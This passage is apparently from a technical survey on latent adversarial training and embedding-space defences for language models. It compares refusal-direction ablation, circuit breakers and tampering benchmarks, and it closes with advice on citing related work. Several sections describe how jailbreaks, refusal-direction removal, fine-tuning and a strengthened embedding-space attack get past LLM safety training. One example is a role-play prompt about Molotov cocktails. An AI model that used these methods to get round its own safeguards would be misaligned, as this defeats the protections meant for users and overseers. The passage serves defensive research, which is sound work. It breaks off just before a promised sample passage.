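| Prefilling | 27.7 | 7.3 ± 1.6 | 4.3 ± 2.1 | 14.6 ± 9.5 |
| AutoPrompt | 8.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.7 ± 0.1 | 2.1 ± 0.0 |
| GCG | 16.8 | 0.7 ± 0.3 | 1.9 ± 0.3 | 8.0 ± 1.3 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 20.8 | 2.6 ± 0.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

R2D2 did slightly better than embedding-space training against GCG and AutoPrompt, the attacks most like the suffixes it trains on, but worse against PAIR, prefilling and many-shot attacks. It also uses far more compute.

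Sheshadri and colleagues report that the version with LAT was the most robust on average. Under the StrongReject judge, LAT could improve the average over the six attacks by at most 1.7 points, because embedding-space training had already lowered it from 15.2% to 1.7%. The largest possible gain on any single attack was 4.3 points, on prefilling, where the standard error was 2.1.

Sheshadri and colleagues found similar overall trends with the HarmBench judge, which labels more attacks as successful and so leaves more room for improvement. But they checked some StrongReject verdicts by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the "successful" attacks were false alarms. With success rates this low, false alarms could easily determine which method looks better.

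Adding LAT had mixed effects on general ability. It raised the MMLU score, and it raised the share of harmless requests answered from 94.4% to 96.2%, a difference within the standard errors. It lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model answers open questions, from 0.622 to 0.586. Adding LAT required no additional passes through the model.

On Llama-3-8B, Sheshadri and colleagues compared plain refusal training with a version that also perturbs both embeddings and hidden layers. With the perturbations, the MMLU score fell from 63.9% to 61.3%, with a standard error of 0.9 points, and MT-Bench fell from 0.836 to 0.829. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. The success rate of PAIR attacks fell from 14.3% to 3.3%, and that of prefilling attacks fell from 13.5% to 6.8%. Because the comparison doesn't include a version that perturbs only the embeddings, we can't tell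 which kind of perturbation caused the gains or the losses. Some simple prompts also still worked on the trained model. In one, the user posed as a pupil who had heard about Molotov cocktails at school and asked about their history and how to make one.

### What the training does to refusal

A model's internal representation of refusal might reveal differences that attack success rates don't show. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the residual stream, and that removing this direction makes a model comply with harmful requests. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova et al., 2025) used the same technique to compare three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat: the original, one trained further with perturbed embeddings, and one trained further with perturbations at layer 4.

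For each model, they took 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions, recorded the activations at the last token in layer 14, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Scaled to length 1, the result is the refusal direction $\hat{r}$. They then removed this direction from every activation $x$, at all layers and positions:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^\top x.$$

For example, if $\hat{r}$ is (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The operation deletes whatever the model stored along that direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

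They tried this on 520 harmful requests, using directions from the model itself and from other versions of it. Each cell gives the percentage of requests that the model still refused, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Model under attack | Original model's direction | Embedding-trained model's direction | LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4 (16.9–23.9) | – | 10.8 (8.1–13.4) |
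| Embedding-space training | 24.0 (20.4–27.7) | 38.1 (33.9–42.3) | 13.7 (10.7–16.6) |
| LAT | 25.8 (22.0–29.5) | – | 16.9 (13.7–20.1) |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to its own refusal direction. With their own directions, the embedding-trained model refused 38.1% of requests and the LAT model only 16.9%. (The original model's 20.4% is close enough to the LAT model's figure for the intervals to overlap.)

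That conclusion holds when each model is attacked with its own direction, but it makes embedding-space training look safer than it is. The LAT model's direction cut the embedding-trained model's refusal rate to 13.7%, so the embedding-trained model's own direction was a poor attack. An attacker who has the weights can use whichever direction works best. With the most damaging direction tested on each model, the original refused 10.8% of requests, the embedding-trained model 13.7% and the LAT model 16.9%. The LAT model held up best by this measure, although its interval overlaps with the embedding-trained model's.

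To find out why the LAT model's direction was so effective, Abbas and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to the differences between harmful and harmless activations. This finds the directions along which the differences vary most. In the original model, the top direction accounted for 49.4% of the variation and the next for 4.8%. The figures were similar after embedding-space training, at 43.8% and 4.8%. After LAT, they were about 54% and 20%.

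They expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions, but they interpret the result as showing the opposite, that LAT concentrates refusal so that a single vector captures it better. This is plausible, but most of the increase is in the second direction, and their attack removes only one direction. The harmful and harmless instructions also came from different datasets and differ in topic and style, so some of the variation may be unrelated to refusal.

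The confidence intervals cover only the choice of test requests, not how much the results would vary if the models were trained again. No copy of Llama 2 received the extra training without perturbations, so some of the differences from the original model may come from the extra training itself.

### Intrinsic dimension and the choice of layer

*Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why the best layer might differ between models, based on the fact that activations may vary in far fewer ways than they have coordinates. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the smallest number of variables that can describe it. For example, points on a wire bent through a room have three coordinates each, but their intrinsic dimension is one because the distance along the wire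 is enough to locate them.

Their account relies on the manifold conjecture that real data lies on a low-dimensional surface and that a model's behaviour away from that surface is undefined. Perturbations that leave the surface should make the model more robust by teaching it to behave well there. Perturbations that stay on the surface resemble extra training data, so they should improve ordinary accuracy. The smaller the intrinsic dimension compared with the layer's size, the more likely a perturbation is to leave the surface. If activations vary in only 20 of 768 dimensions, a random perturbation has on average less than 3% of its squared length in those 20.

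To estimate the intrinsic dimension $I$, Altinisik and colleagues divide the distance from each point to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. In theory this ratio μ has the density

$$f(\mu \mid I) = I\,\mu^{-(I+1)},$$

so the chance that it exceeds 2 is $2^{-I}$. That is one half for points on a wire but about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. They also measured directly how far adversarial perturbations left the surface, by checking how badly the main directions of ordinary activations could reconstruct the perturbed ones. The two measures correlated strongly in almost all the models they examined.

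In BERT and RoBERTa, the intrinsic dimension relative to the layer's size falls with depth and is lowest at the last layer. It rises with depth in image models and in Llama-2-7B, Vicuna and Mistral-7B, which are decoders, models that generate text one token at a time. The difference between BERT-style models and image models could explain why perturbing the first layer tends to make BERT-style models more accurate, as FreeLB did, and image classifiers less accurate.

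A method called SMAAT perturbs whichever layer has the lowest intrinsic dimension. For BERT and RoBERTa this is the last layer, so the attack doesn't need to backpropagate through the whole network. Altinisik and colleagues report that SMAAT improves robustness.

| Model | AG News | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 8.6% | 15.7% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 6.0% | 5.8% | 19.0% |

In the 2024 version, SMAAT needs 25–33% of the GPU time of standard adversarial training. According to the abstract of the conference version, *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2025), SMAAT cuts GPU time by 25–33%, a much smaller saving.

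The intrinsic-dimension account offers little support for LAT in chat models. Their first layer has the lowest intrinsic dimension, so SMAAT would perturb the input, which Altinisik and colleagues acknowledge is standard adversarial training. If intrinsic dimension were all that mattered, perturbing Llama 2's embeddings should protect it better than perturbing layer 4, or layers 8 to 30.

The LAT experiments fit this account only loosely. Casper and colleagues got their best results on Llama 2 from an early layer, which is roughly consistent with it. But for DeBERTa they chose layer 3 of 24, even though it belongs to the BERT family, where the last layer should be best for robustness. They also wanted good ordinary accuracy, so this choice doesn't clearly contradict the account. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing several layers than from perturbing one, which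 a rule for picking a single layer can't explain.

A more direct test is to train with perturbations at different layers. In conference slides, Altinisik and colleagues report that when they did this with Llama 2, BERT and the image model VGG, perturbing layers with lower intrinsic dimension gave more robustness and less ordinary accuracy. This supports the account, but they tested only three models, and early and late layers also differ in other ways, such as how much of the network remains to correct a perturbation.

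### Newer models

No published experiment from 2026 seems to train the same recent chat model with each method separately. Fu and Wang compare two versions of embedding-space training with each other, and He and colleagues test LAT only on classifiers.

He and colleagues conclude that their low-compute version of LAT should avoid very late layers, which is consistent with Casper and colleagues' preference for early layers.

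Other recent work looks at how to choose the perturbations within the hidden layers. *Targeted* LAT depends on examples of harmful answers. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) drops the fixed target to cover a wider range of unwanted behaviour, and reports much better resistance to jailbreaks without excessive refusals.

*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) trains Llama-3-8B on simulated versions of the activations that jailbreaks produce, and measures how much of the space of real jailbreak activations the simulated ones cover. With adversarial perturbations, coverage rose quickly for every family of attacks and the model soon became more robust. When the perturbations were not adversarial, coverage stayed low and robustness levelled off early. Coverage may be a better guide than depth for choosing where to perturb. A hidden layer would then be a good choice if small changes there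 resemble the changes that real jailbreaks cause, and the answer could differ between models and kinds of jailbreak.

A fair comparison would train three copies of one recent model on the same data, one with perturbed embeddings, one with perturbed hidden layers and one with both, and tune each with equal effort. Developers may not need to wait for this comparison, since they can perturb both at once without extra passes through the model.

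## Do models trained this way withstand embedding-space attacks?

Models trained with CAT or latent adversarial training (LAT) probably don't withstand embedding-space attacks if the attacker has the weights and sets no limit on the perturbation. Both methods teach a model to behave well while an adversary alters its vectors, but few experiments have directly tested whether the finished model resists such attacks. The clearest evidence comes from circuit breakers, a related defence that also retrains a model's hidden layers. Its developers reported that an embedding-space attack succeeded on 10–16% of requests, but other researchers soon raised this to 100% by improving the attack.

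### What "robust" can mean

In a given paper, "robust" may mean that a model resists text jailbreaks, that it resists perturbations about as small as those in its training, or that it resists an attacker who can feed it any vectors. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another, because text, small perturbations and freely chosen vectors reach different points in the embedding space.

In the earlier toy model, training slowed the attack but did not prevent it. The trained model's compliance score was $z' = -1 - a + 0.5\,b$, and it complied when the score was above 0. It refused all four tokens and every perturbation within its training budget. But each signed step of 0.25 raises the score by 0.375, so an attacker who starts from (1, 0) and has no limit reaches (−0.5, 1.5) after six steps, where the score is 0.25 and the model complies. Before training, the same attack took three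 steps. A tester who stopped after five steps would have found no weakness in the trained model.

Resistance to an unlimited attacker would be a much stronger result. A model that withstood every appended block of 20 vectors would also withstand every text suffix of 20 tokens, since the embeddings of real tokens are among the vectors the attacker could have chosen. (It might still give in to a reworded request.)

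Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, point out that in other fields an unlimited attack on continuous inputs should always succeed. They treat a much lower success rate as a sign that something may be wrong with the test, but concede that this rule might not apply to language models. A few appended vectors can't overwrite the request, and a model might begin its answer as the attacker wants and then write nothing useful, which is what circuit breakers are meant to make it do.

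### The circuit-breaker case

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argue that refusal training and adversarial training leave a model able to give harmful answers if someone gets past the refusal. Their defence changes the model's activations when it writes harmful text, whatever the prompt. Unlike LAT, it doesn't use an adversary during training.

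The training program compares a frozen copy of the original model with the copy it is training. If $x_s$ is a harmful text, $x_r$ an ordinary conversation, and $h$ the hidden activations at the chosen layers, it minimises

$$c_s\,\text{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\, h_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big) + c_r\,\big\|h_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - h_{\text{new}}(x_r)\big\|_2.$$

The cosine is 1 when the old and new activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore turns the activations for harmful text away from their original direction. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so turning the activations past a right angle doesn't reduce the loss further. Later layers can't use the turned activations, and the model tends to produce gibberish or a refusal. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary conversations where they were. Training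 begins with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

Llama 3 refuses most harmful requests, so it rarely enters the states that the training is supposed to change. Zou and colleagues got around this by training on the harmful answers without the requests.

They tested the defence on HarmBench requests. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
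|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Embedding-space attack | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Shifting activations along a refusal direction | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |

The models' general abilities hardly changed. Schwinn and colleagues later described the success rates as close to zero for nearly all attacks, which fits the Llama 3 results better than the Mistral ones.

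The embedding-space attack in the table appears to have been weak. It failed on about a fifth of requests even against the ordinary Llama 3, which had no special defence.

In July 2024, Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to this attack. They replaced plain gradient steps with signed ones, because the original attack was very sensitive to its step size. They started the vectors from the embeddings of a sentence asking the model to follow instructions instead of a row of the letter "x", because with the original start the model would write the target opening and then continue with more x's. They also had the model generate 20 responses, one after every five steps, and counted the attack as a success if any response was harmful.

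| Version of the attack | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Signed steps and new starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 responses per request | 100% | 100% |

Signed steps and the new starting text account for roughly half of the increase and require no extra computation. The rest comes from allowing 20 tries. Someone with their own copy of the model can try 20 times, so 100% is the relevant figure for such an attacker. But it isn't comparable with the original figures, which were measured without the extra tries. The same attack also reached 100% on three ordinary models, so we can't tell from this measure whether circuit breakers made an attack any harder.

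Counting the best of 20 responses also magnifies the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses would raise at least one false alarm on 64% of requests. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 random responses and found one false alarm, on a request where other responses were harmful. They also found three harmful responses among 20 that the judge passed as harmless. They conclude that the judge probably didn't inflate the result. Even if it did, the middle row of the table still shows that the original test greatly overstated the defence's strength against this attack.

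Schwinn and colleagues attacked the same two models again for their NeurIPS paper, using 2,000 steps instead of the 200 they used on ordinary models. They again reached 100% success. The longer run wasn't needed to break the defence, since Schwinn and Geisler had done it in about 100 steps. The result for universal vectors is more informative. They succeeded on 97.5% of unseen requests for Mistral and 96.25% for Llama 3.

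They also ran three text attacks (GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR) on the Llama 3 model with circuit breakers. None succeeded on a single request, although the same model looked completely unsafe under an embedding-space attack.

Zou and colleagues call the embedding-space attack an unrealistically strong threat, and Schwinn and Geisler agree that it is for closed models. Circuit breakers could still be useful for a service that accepts only text. Schwinn and Geisler mention early reports of people getting past circuit breakers by hand, for example by putting spaces into the harmful part of a request, but give no success rates.

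### Tests of LAT-trained models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested LAT alongside other defences in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They use "tampering" for any attack that changes a model's weights or activations, including embedding-space attacks. In their first experiment, they used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget potentially dangerous biology, then tried to recover the knowledge with five text attacks and six tampering attacks. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score about 25%. TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

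| Model | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Adding LAT to RMU didn't help here. The model with LAT scored higher both before and after the attacks, and the best tampering attack raised both models' scores by about the same amount. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that LAT made RMU forget more, so the result seems to depend on the base model and the training settings. TAR resisted the attacks best, but its model could barely hold a conversation, scoring 0.12 on MT-Bench compared with 0.78 for the original.

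The last column mostly measures the effect of fine-tuning, which was the most effective kind of tampering. A single training step on 64 passages from harmless biology papers raised the scores of six of the eight methods by more than 25 points. Those passages shouldn't have contained the dangerous facts, so the models must have kept most of what they were supposed to forget.

Che and colleagues' embedding-space attack was much more restricted than Schwinn and Geisler's. It perturbed only the embeddings of a fixed sentence that introduces the questions, and it limited the perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm. A second attack did the same to the hidden activations at layer 5. Each attack used 600 forward and 600 backward passes. The results therefore provide some evidence about resistance to limited perturbations, but they can't establish how LAT would fare against an unlimited attacker.

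The second experiment tested refusals in nine published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including one trained with LAT and a control with refusal training but no LAT. Every safety-trained version failed under some form of tampering. Fine-tuning was especially effective, though it used at most 64 harmful examples and 16 steps.

Che and colleagues also found that, across 65 unlearned models, those that gave up more knowledge under embedding-space or latent attacks tended to give up more under text attacks. The link was weaker for a secret text attack by the UK AI Security Institute. They found no clear link among the refusal-trained models, but there were only nine of these. Resistance to one kind of attack is therefore some evidence of resistance to another, but not enough to replace a direct test.

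In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models were hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by other researchers, including one trained with LAT and one with circuit breakers. For each fine-tuning attack on each model, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. They measured harmfulness with StrongReject, which scores answers from 0 to 1.

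Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. After malicious tampering, the models with LAT and circuit breakers refused about 9–13% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the unhardened Llama 3. On this measure, LAT gave no lasting protection against someone who can change the weights, which isn't surprising because it never trains against such changes.

The embedding-space attack in *TamperBench* had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which seems to conflict with Schwinn and Geisler's 100% success rate. Hossain and colleagues used Schwinn and Geisler's settings of 20 vectors, 100 signed steps and a step size of 0.001. They didn't adjust these for each model because one run took seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning attack, presumably because the attack optimises new vectors for every request, while a fine-tuned model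 can answer all of them. These settings also limited the attack, since no coordinate could move by more than 0.1. *TamperBench* used StrongReject scores, which fall when an answer is vague or unconvincing, whereas Schwinn and Geisler counted an attack as successful if any of 20 responses was harmful. Since the attack was mild even against models with no special defence, a low score for the LAT model would not show that LAT had protected it.

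LAT looks better in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which compares models pretrained on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats with models that had this knowledge suppressed after pretraining. The paper tests them with attacks on the activations at layers 0, 8, 16, 24 and 30. Circuit breakers combined with LAT did better than filtering on multiple-choice questions, but filtering did better on cloze tests, which require completing a statement without a list of options. So LAT can help models resist latent attacks, at least alongside another defence. No model withstood fine-tuning combined with relevant documents in the prompt.

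The success rates described earlier for CAT and CAPO, which train on embedding-space attacks, are for text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues' comparison of attacks on Gemma-2B measured only the loss, not how often the model gave a harmful answer. Slightly more evidence exists for R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes. In Zou and colleagues' tests against R2D2, GCG succeeded on 7.8% of requests, while their embedding-space attack succeeded on 46.3%, even though it was weak.

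Neither Che and colleagues nor Hossain and colleagues tried an unlimited embedding-space attack tuned to a LAT model. Such attacks easily broke circuit breakers, so LAT and CAT probably wouldn't withstand one either.

### What a fair test needs

A tester should first run the attack on the same model without the defence. If an unlimited attack fails on a fifth of requests even then, the tester needs to improve it before using it to judge a defence. The tester can then increase the number of steps until the success rate stops rising, and try several step sizes and starting points. Settings that work on the original model may not suit the hardened one, because training may have changed how strongly that model responds to each step.

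A defence can look very effective if it is tested only against a weak attack. *TamperBench* shows this with Booster, a defence that tries to reduce what a model learns from harmful fine-tuning. Against a weakened attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, a tuned version of Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, every version of Booster that Hossain and colleagues tried scored at least 0.82.

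Restarts from different random points help when an attack gets stuck at a poor solution. Generating several responses during one attack takes less compute, and Schwinn and Geisler found it sufficient, but it mainly finds successful vectors that later steps would make worse. In either case, the attack should get the same number of tries on the undefended model, and the paper should report the success rate for one try as well as for all of them. If the test includes several kinds of attack, the "at least one" rate from *MixAT* reflects the worst case better than an average, because an attacker needs only one method that works.

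Tests should also assume that the attacker knows about the defence. Zou and colleagues tried another safeguard, a small classifier that reads the model's activations and stops the answer if they look harmful. Their embedding-space attack then succeeded on only 12–17% of requests, but they acknowledge that it didn't try to fool the classifier. Someone running the model on their own hardware could also remove the classifier.

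Next, the tester has to check that the output is useful. StrongReject partly measures this by scoring how specific and convincing an answer is, but a convincing answer can be wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that when they selected only for harmfulness, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. A model damaged this way may comply with every request but answer most of them incorrectly. To see whether an embedding-space attack does similar damage, a tester could ask ordinary benchmark questions with the attack vectors in place. The most direct way to check correctness is to use questions with known answers, as Che and colleagues did.

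Even a correct answer may have come from the attack vectors, as in Jiang and Haghtalab's experiment with GPT-2. Che and colleagues guard against this with universal attacks, optimising one perturbation on 64 questions and applying it to others, so it couldn't contain a separate answer for each. It could still give the model information about the format of the test. The original model's score rose from 70% to 75% under the best text attack, which suggests that attacks can improve scores without recovering anything hidden.

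A stricter control is to run the same attack on a model that never learned the material. The filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* could serve this purpose for biology. If the attack raises the unlearned model's score by 30 points and the filtered model's by 5, most of the 30-point gain probably comes from knowledge that the unlearned model still had.

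## Does a paper on latent adversarial training need to discuss embedding-space attacks in its related work?

A paper that proposes a new form of latent adversarial training (LAT) for language models should discuss embedding-space training, the most closely related method, and give embedding-space attacks at least a sentence. It needs to say more about these attacks if it claims that a model's weights are safe to release or that training has removed knowledge from a model, because the attacks can test those claims directly. The main conferences have only general rules about related work, and published LAT papers differ considerably in how they cover the subject.

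### How published papers have handled it

Casper and colleagues discuss embedding-space attacks in a paragraph on latent-space attacks in language models. One sentence cites twelve works on attacking word embeddings and training on the perturbations, including FreeLB, SMART, CAT and the two papers in which Schwinn and colleagues presented the embedding-space attack. Casper and colleagues cite the same twelve again when they introduce embedding-space training as a baseline.

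The list is a good guide to the literature, but the sentence isn't quite accurate. The two papers by Schwinn and colleagues present attacks and don't train a model to resist them. Another of the twelve, by Geisler and colleagues, presents what Xhonneux and colleagues describe as a discrete attack that uses optimisation in embedding space. Someone who read only this sentence would think of perturbed embeddings as a training technique and might not realise that people also use them to break models. The paper's threat model partly makes up for this by excluding attackers who can reach the hidden activations.

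In their related work, Sheshadri and colleagues describe CAT in one sentence as similar, concurrent work that differs in which layer is perturbed. They also use embedding-space training as a baseline. That sentence and the experiment probably help a reader more than twelve citations would, because they show what perturbing the deeper layers adds. But all six attacks in their jailbreak tests use text, so the tests don't show how the trained models would fare against someone who sets the input vectors, which anyone who downloads the published models can do.

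Xhonneux and colleagues write about embedding-space training and discuss LAT as related work. They give embedding-space attacks one sentence, as a threat to both safety training and unlearning. They describe the work of Casper and colleagues as concurrent, and stress that their own method, CAT, uses targeted attacks, whereas Casper and colleagues use untargeted ones.

That distinction was fair in May 2024, but in July Sheshadri and colleagues introduced targeted LAT. Since then, the main difference between the two approaches has been which layer they perturb. A paper that repeated the old distinction now would be out of date.

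Later papers describe this history less carefully. In July 2026, He and colleagues described LAT as "subsequent work" that extends CAT to the intermediate layers, citing both Sheshadri and Casper. This is right for Sheshadri and colleagues, but Casper and colleagues published in March 2024, two months before CAT. They later added a citation to CAT, so a reader of the current version could conclude that CAT came first. Describing LAT as an extension of CAT also misrepresents its origins, because researchers were perturbing the hidden layers of image classifiers by 2018.

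He and colleagues cite CAT and two of its successors, but their introduction and related-work section don't mention the attacks by Schwinn and colleagues. This omission seems reasonable because they train classifiers to withstand suffixes made of real tokens and make no claim about attackers who can choose vectors.

Zhang and colleagues (May 2026), whose method WARDEN builds on embedding-space training, give LAT one sentence. They list it under "orthogonal" defences, next to a method that uses a second model to protect the first at runtime. They contrast these defences with WARDEN, which they describe as a training-time method that directly improves the model's robustness. But LAT also directly improves robustness during training, so a reader can't learn from this contrast how LAT and WARDEN differ.

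Interpretability researchers have said even less. In 2025, Abbas and colleagues compared a LAT-trained model with an embedding-trained one, and explained in a sentence that researchers usually perturb embeddings because text isn't differentiable. Their fourteen references include neither CAT nor any paper on embedding-space attacks. The missing attack papers are the more noticeable gap, because the paper has a section on ways to get past refusal training that take few resources. That section covers fine-tuning, activation steering and removing the refusal direction, and an embedding-space attack would have fit there too.

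### What the reviewing rules ask for

Conferences distinguish earlier work, which authors should know about, from work too recent for them to take fully into account. In its main track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) counts papers that appeared online after 1 March 2026 as contemporaneous. Reviewers shouldn't reject a submission because of a comparison with such a paper, but NeurIPS still expects authors to cite and discuss it, and to compare results where feasible. It treats preprints like published papers, and any paper that influenced the submission counts as prior work, whatever its date.

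ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, asked less of authors in 2026. It set a two-month window and did not require comparisons with papers available only as preprints. It strongly encouraged authors to cite any such papers they knew of, but told reviewers not to reject a paper for a missing comparison.

Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, authors must cite publications that significantly influenced their work, but should cite only relevant ones. ICML too sets a two-month window, which doesn't apply to recent papers by an overlapping set of authors. This exception could affect LAT research, where the same people often work on several papers. Casper, for example, co-wrote both of the main LAT papers from 2024.

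ACL, the main association for computational linguistics, expects authors to cite all relevant refereed publications but may excuse them for missing a preprint, especially a recent or little-known one. It doesn't require detailed comparisons with work that appeared less than three months before the deadline. It asks reviewers to point out any missing work, but to give authors the benefit of the doubt if that work exists only as a preprint.

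Rules like these would have excused some omissions in 2024. If NeurIPS had used a cut-off of 1 March that year, the paper by Casper and colleagues would have counted as contemporaneous for anyone submitting in May, but Xhonneux and colleagues discussed it anyway.

The rules no longer excuse these omissions. The fuller paper by Schwinn and colleagues appeared at NeurIPS in 2024, so it is refereed and well outside every window. The final version of the paper by Casper and colleagues appeared in a journal in 2025, and ACL wants authors to cite the refereed version alongside or instead of the preprint.

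A paper that presents LAT for chat models without mentioning CAT would do badly on two general review criteria. NeurIPS asks reviewers whether it is clear how a submission differs from previous contributions, with relevant citations, and ICLR asks whether the approach is "well-placed in the literature". That doesn't mean a reviewer should reject the paper over one missing citation.

Reviewers also have to be specific. NeurIPS tells reviewers who question a paper's novelty to give references and point to the existing mechanisms. Since October 2024, ACL Rolling Review, ACL's shared reviewing service, has let authors report reviews that call a paper "not novel" without giving references. So "this has been done in embedding space" isn't an adequate criticism. A useful reviewer would name CAT, say which part of its method the paper shares, and ask what the paper gains by perturbing a deeper layer.

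### Arguments for and against

A paper on LAT has a strong reason to discuss embedding-space training, which is LAT applied at the first layer. Authors who perturb deeper layers need to explain what they gain by doing so. The gain can be small, as it was for Casper and colleagues' text classifier, so readers need a comparison to decide whether LAT is worth the extra work of choosing layers and budgets.

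The case for also discussing embedding-space attacks depends on what the authors claim. A reader told that a model is "robust to latent perturbations" might assume that it also withstands perturbed input embeddings. That assumption is risky because an unlimited attack easily broke circuit breakers. The authors could prevent the misunderstanding with one sentence stating which attacks they tested.

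A paper's threat model may exclude embedding-space attacks. For example, if developers use LAT to protect a text-only service from jailbreaks, nobody outside the company can send it vectors. This is a good reason not to run the attacks but a weaker reason not to mention them, because readers can't know that this attacker was excluded unless it is stated in the paper.

Lack of space is also a weak excuse for leaving out embedding-space work. NeurIPS and ICLR 2027 both allow nine pages of main text, and neither counts references or appendices towards the limit. Discussing the work takes a few lines. Authors can put the results of an extra experiment in an appendix, though reviewers don't have to read it.

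Computation is a more serious constraint. An embedding-space attack on a finished model is quick to run, even if a thorough test takes longer, but a new embedding-space baseline requires another training run. Many research groups, but not all, have the compute for that.

If a paper on latent adversarial training is only about text jailbreaks, it can cite just the training papers, since Xhonneux and colleagues cite the attacks and readers can find them there. Otherwise it should discuss the attacks itself, because a citation to a training paper doesn't tell readers that someone with the weights can apply much larger perturbations to the finished model than those used in training.

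A harder objection is that embedding-space attacks don't deserve special treatment. Someone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which is often more effective. A paper that discussed embedding-space attacks at length without mentioning fine-tuning would mislead readers about the risk. Most LAT papers would do better to include one sentence about attackers who have the weights, with embedding-space attacks and fine-tuning as examples.

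### What different papers need

The table separates the two bodies of work because a paper may need to say a lot about one and little about the other. Its entries are judgements based on the arguments above, not conference requirements.

| Kind of paper | On embedding-space training | On embedding-space attacks |
|---|---|---|
| New LAT method for language models | A paragraph and an experiment | A sentence |
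| Claim that a model is safe to release with its weights | A sentence | A paragraph and an experiment |
| Claim that LAT removes knowledge | A sentence | A paragraph and an experiment |
| Interpretability study of a LAT-trained model | A citation, or a sentence if it compares the two methods | A citation if it discusses ways around refusal |
| LAT for image classifiers | Nothing | Nothing |

Researchers who propose a new LAT method should train the same model on the same data twice, once with perturbed embeddings and once with perturbed hidden layers, and tune both versions equally. If they can't do another training run, they can compare their model with a published CAT model, but they should point out that the training data differs and limit any claim about the benefit of perturbing deeper layers accordingly.

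A paper that only makes LAT faster can discuss embedding-space attacks more briefly, because its natural baseline is ordinary LAT, which He and colleagues used. A sentence on CAT would still help, since a developer who wants to train with little compute might choose CAT instead.

If authors write that latent adversarial training makes open-weight models safe to release, their claim has to hold against people who can set the input vectors. They should run an unlimited embedding-space attack on the model with and without the defence, and try fine-tuning as well. If they have tested only text attacks, they should say so and limit the claim to those. Publishing a model's weights isn't in itself a claim that the model is safe in anyone's hands, since researchers often publish weights so that others can check their results.

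A reviewer could reasonably ask for this test during the discussion period. ICLR allows requests for new experiments if they are limited in scope and help validate the existing results. Attacking a finished model fits that description better than training several new models.

The threat-model objection, that real users can't send vectors to the model, largely doesn't apply when a paper claims that unlearning has removed knowledge. Any knowledge that an embedding-space attack recovers counts against that claim.

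Researchers should also ask each question many times without an attack, because repeated sampling can sometimes recover almost as much knowledge as the attack does. Tests with jailbreaks or retraining, such as those by Sheshadri and colleagues, support the narrower claim that LAT makes the knowledge harder to recover in those ways. A paper that makes only this claim could include a sentence on embedding-space attacks instead of the experiment.

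Interpretability researchers who only study how LAT changes a model's internal representations don't have to test its security, but they should cite the method that produced each model they examine. Abbas and colleagues did this by citing Casper and colleagues, whose code they used for both kinds of training, though a reference to CAT would also have helped readers. If researchers conclude that LAT makes a model more or less vulnerable to someone who has the weights, they should also mention the other attacks that person could use.

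In a paper on latent adversarial training for image classifiers, citing attacks on language models would add nothing, and ICML's rule about relevance would discourage it. An image classifier's input is already continuous, so the closest baseline to latent adversarial training is training on perturbed pixels. A paper on a model that takes both images and text should probably include a sentence on embedding-space attacks, since users of such a model can supply continuous input.

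### A sample passage

Suppose a paper proposes a new LAT method for chat models and tests it against text jailbreaks. Its related work could include these three sentences.

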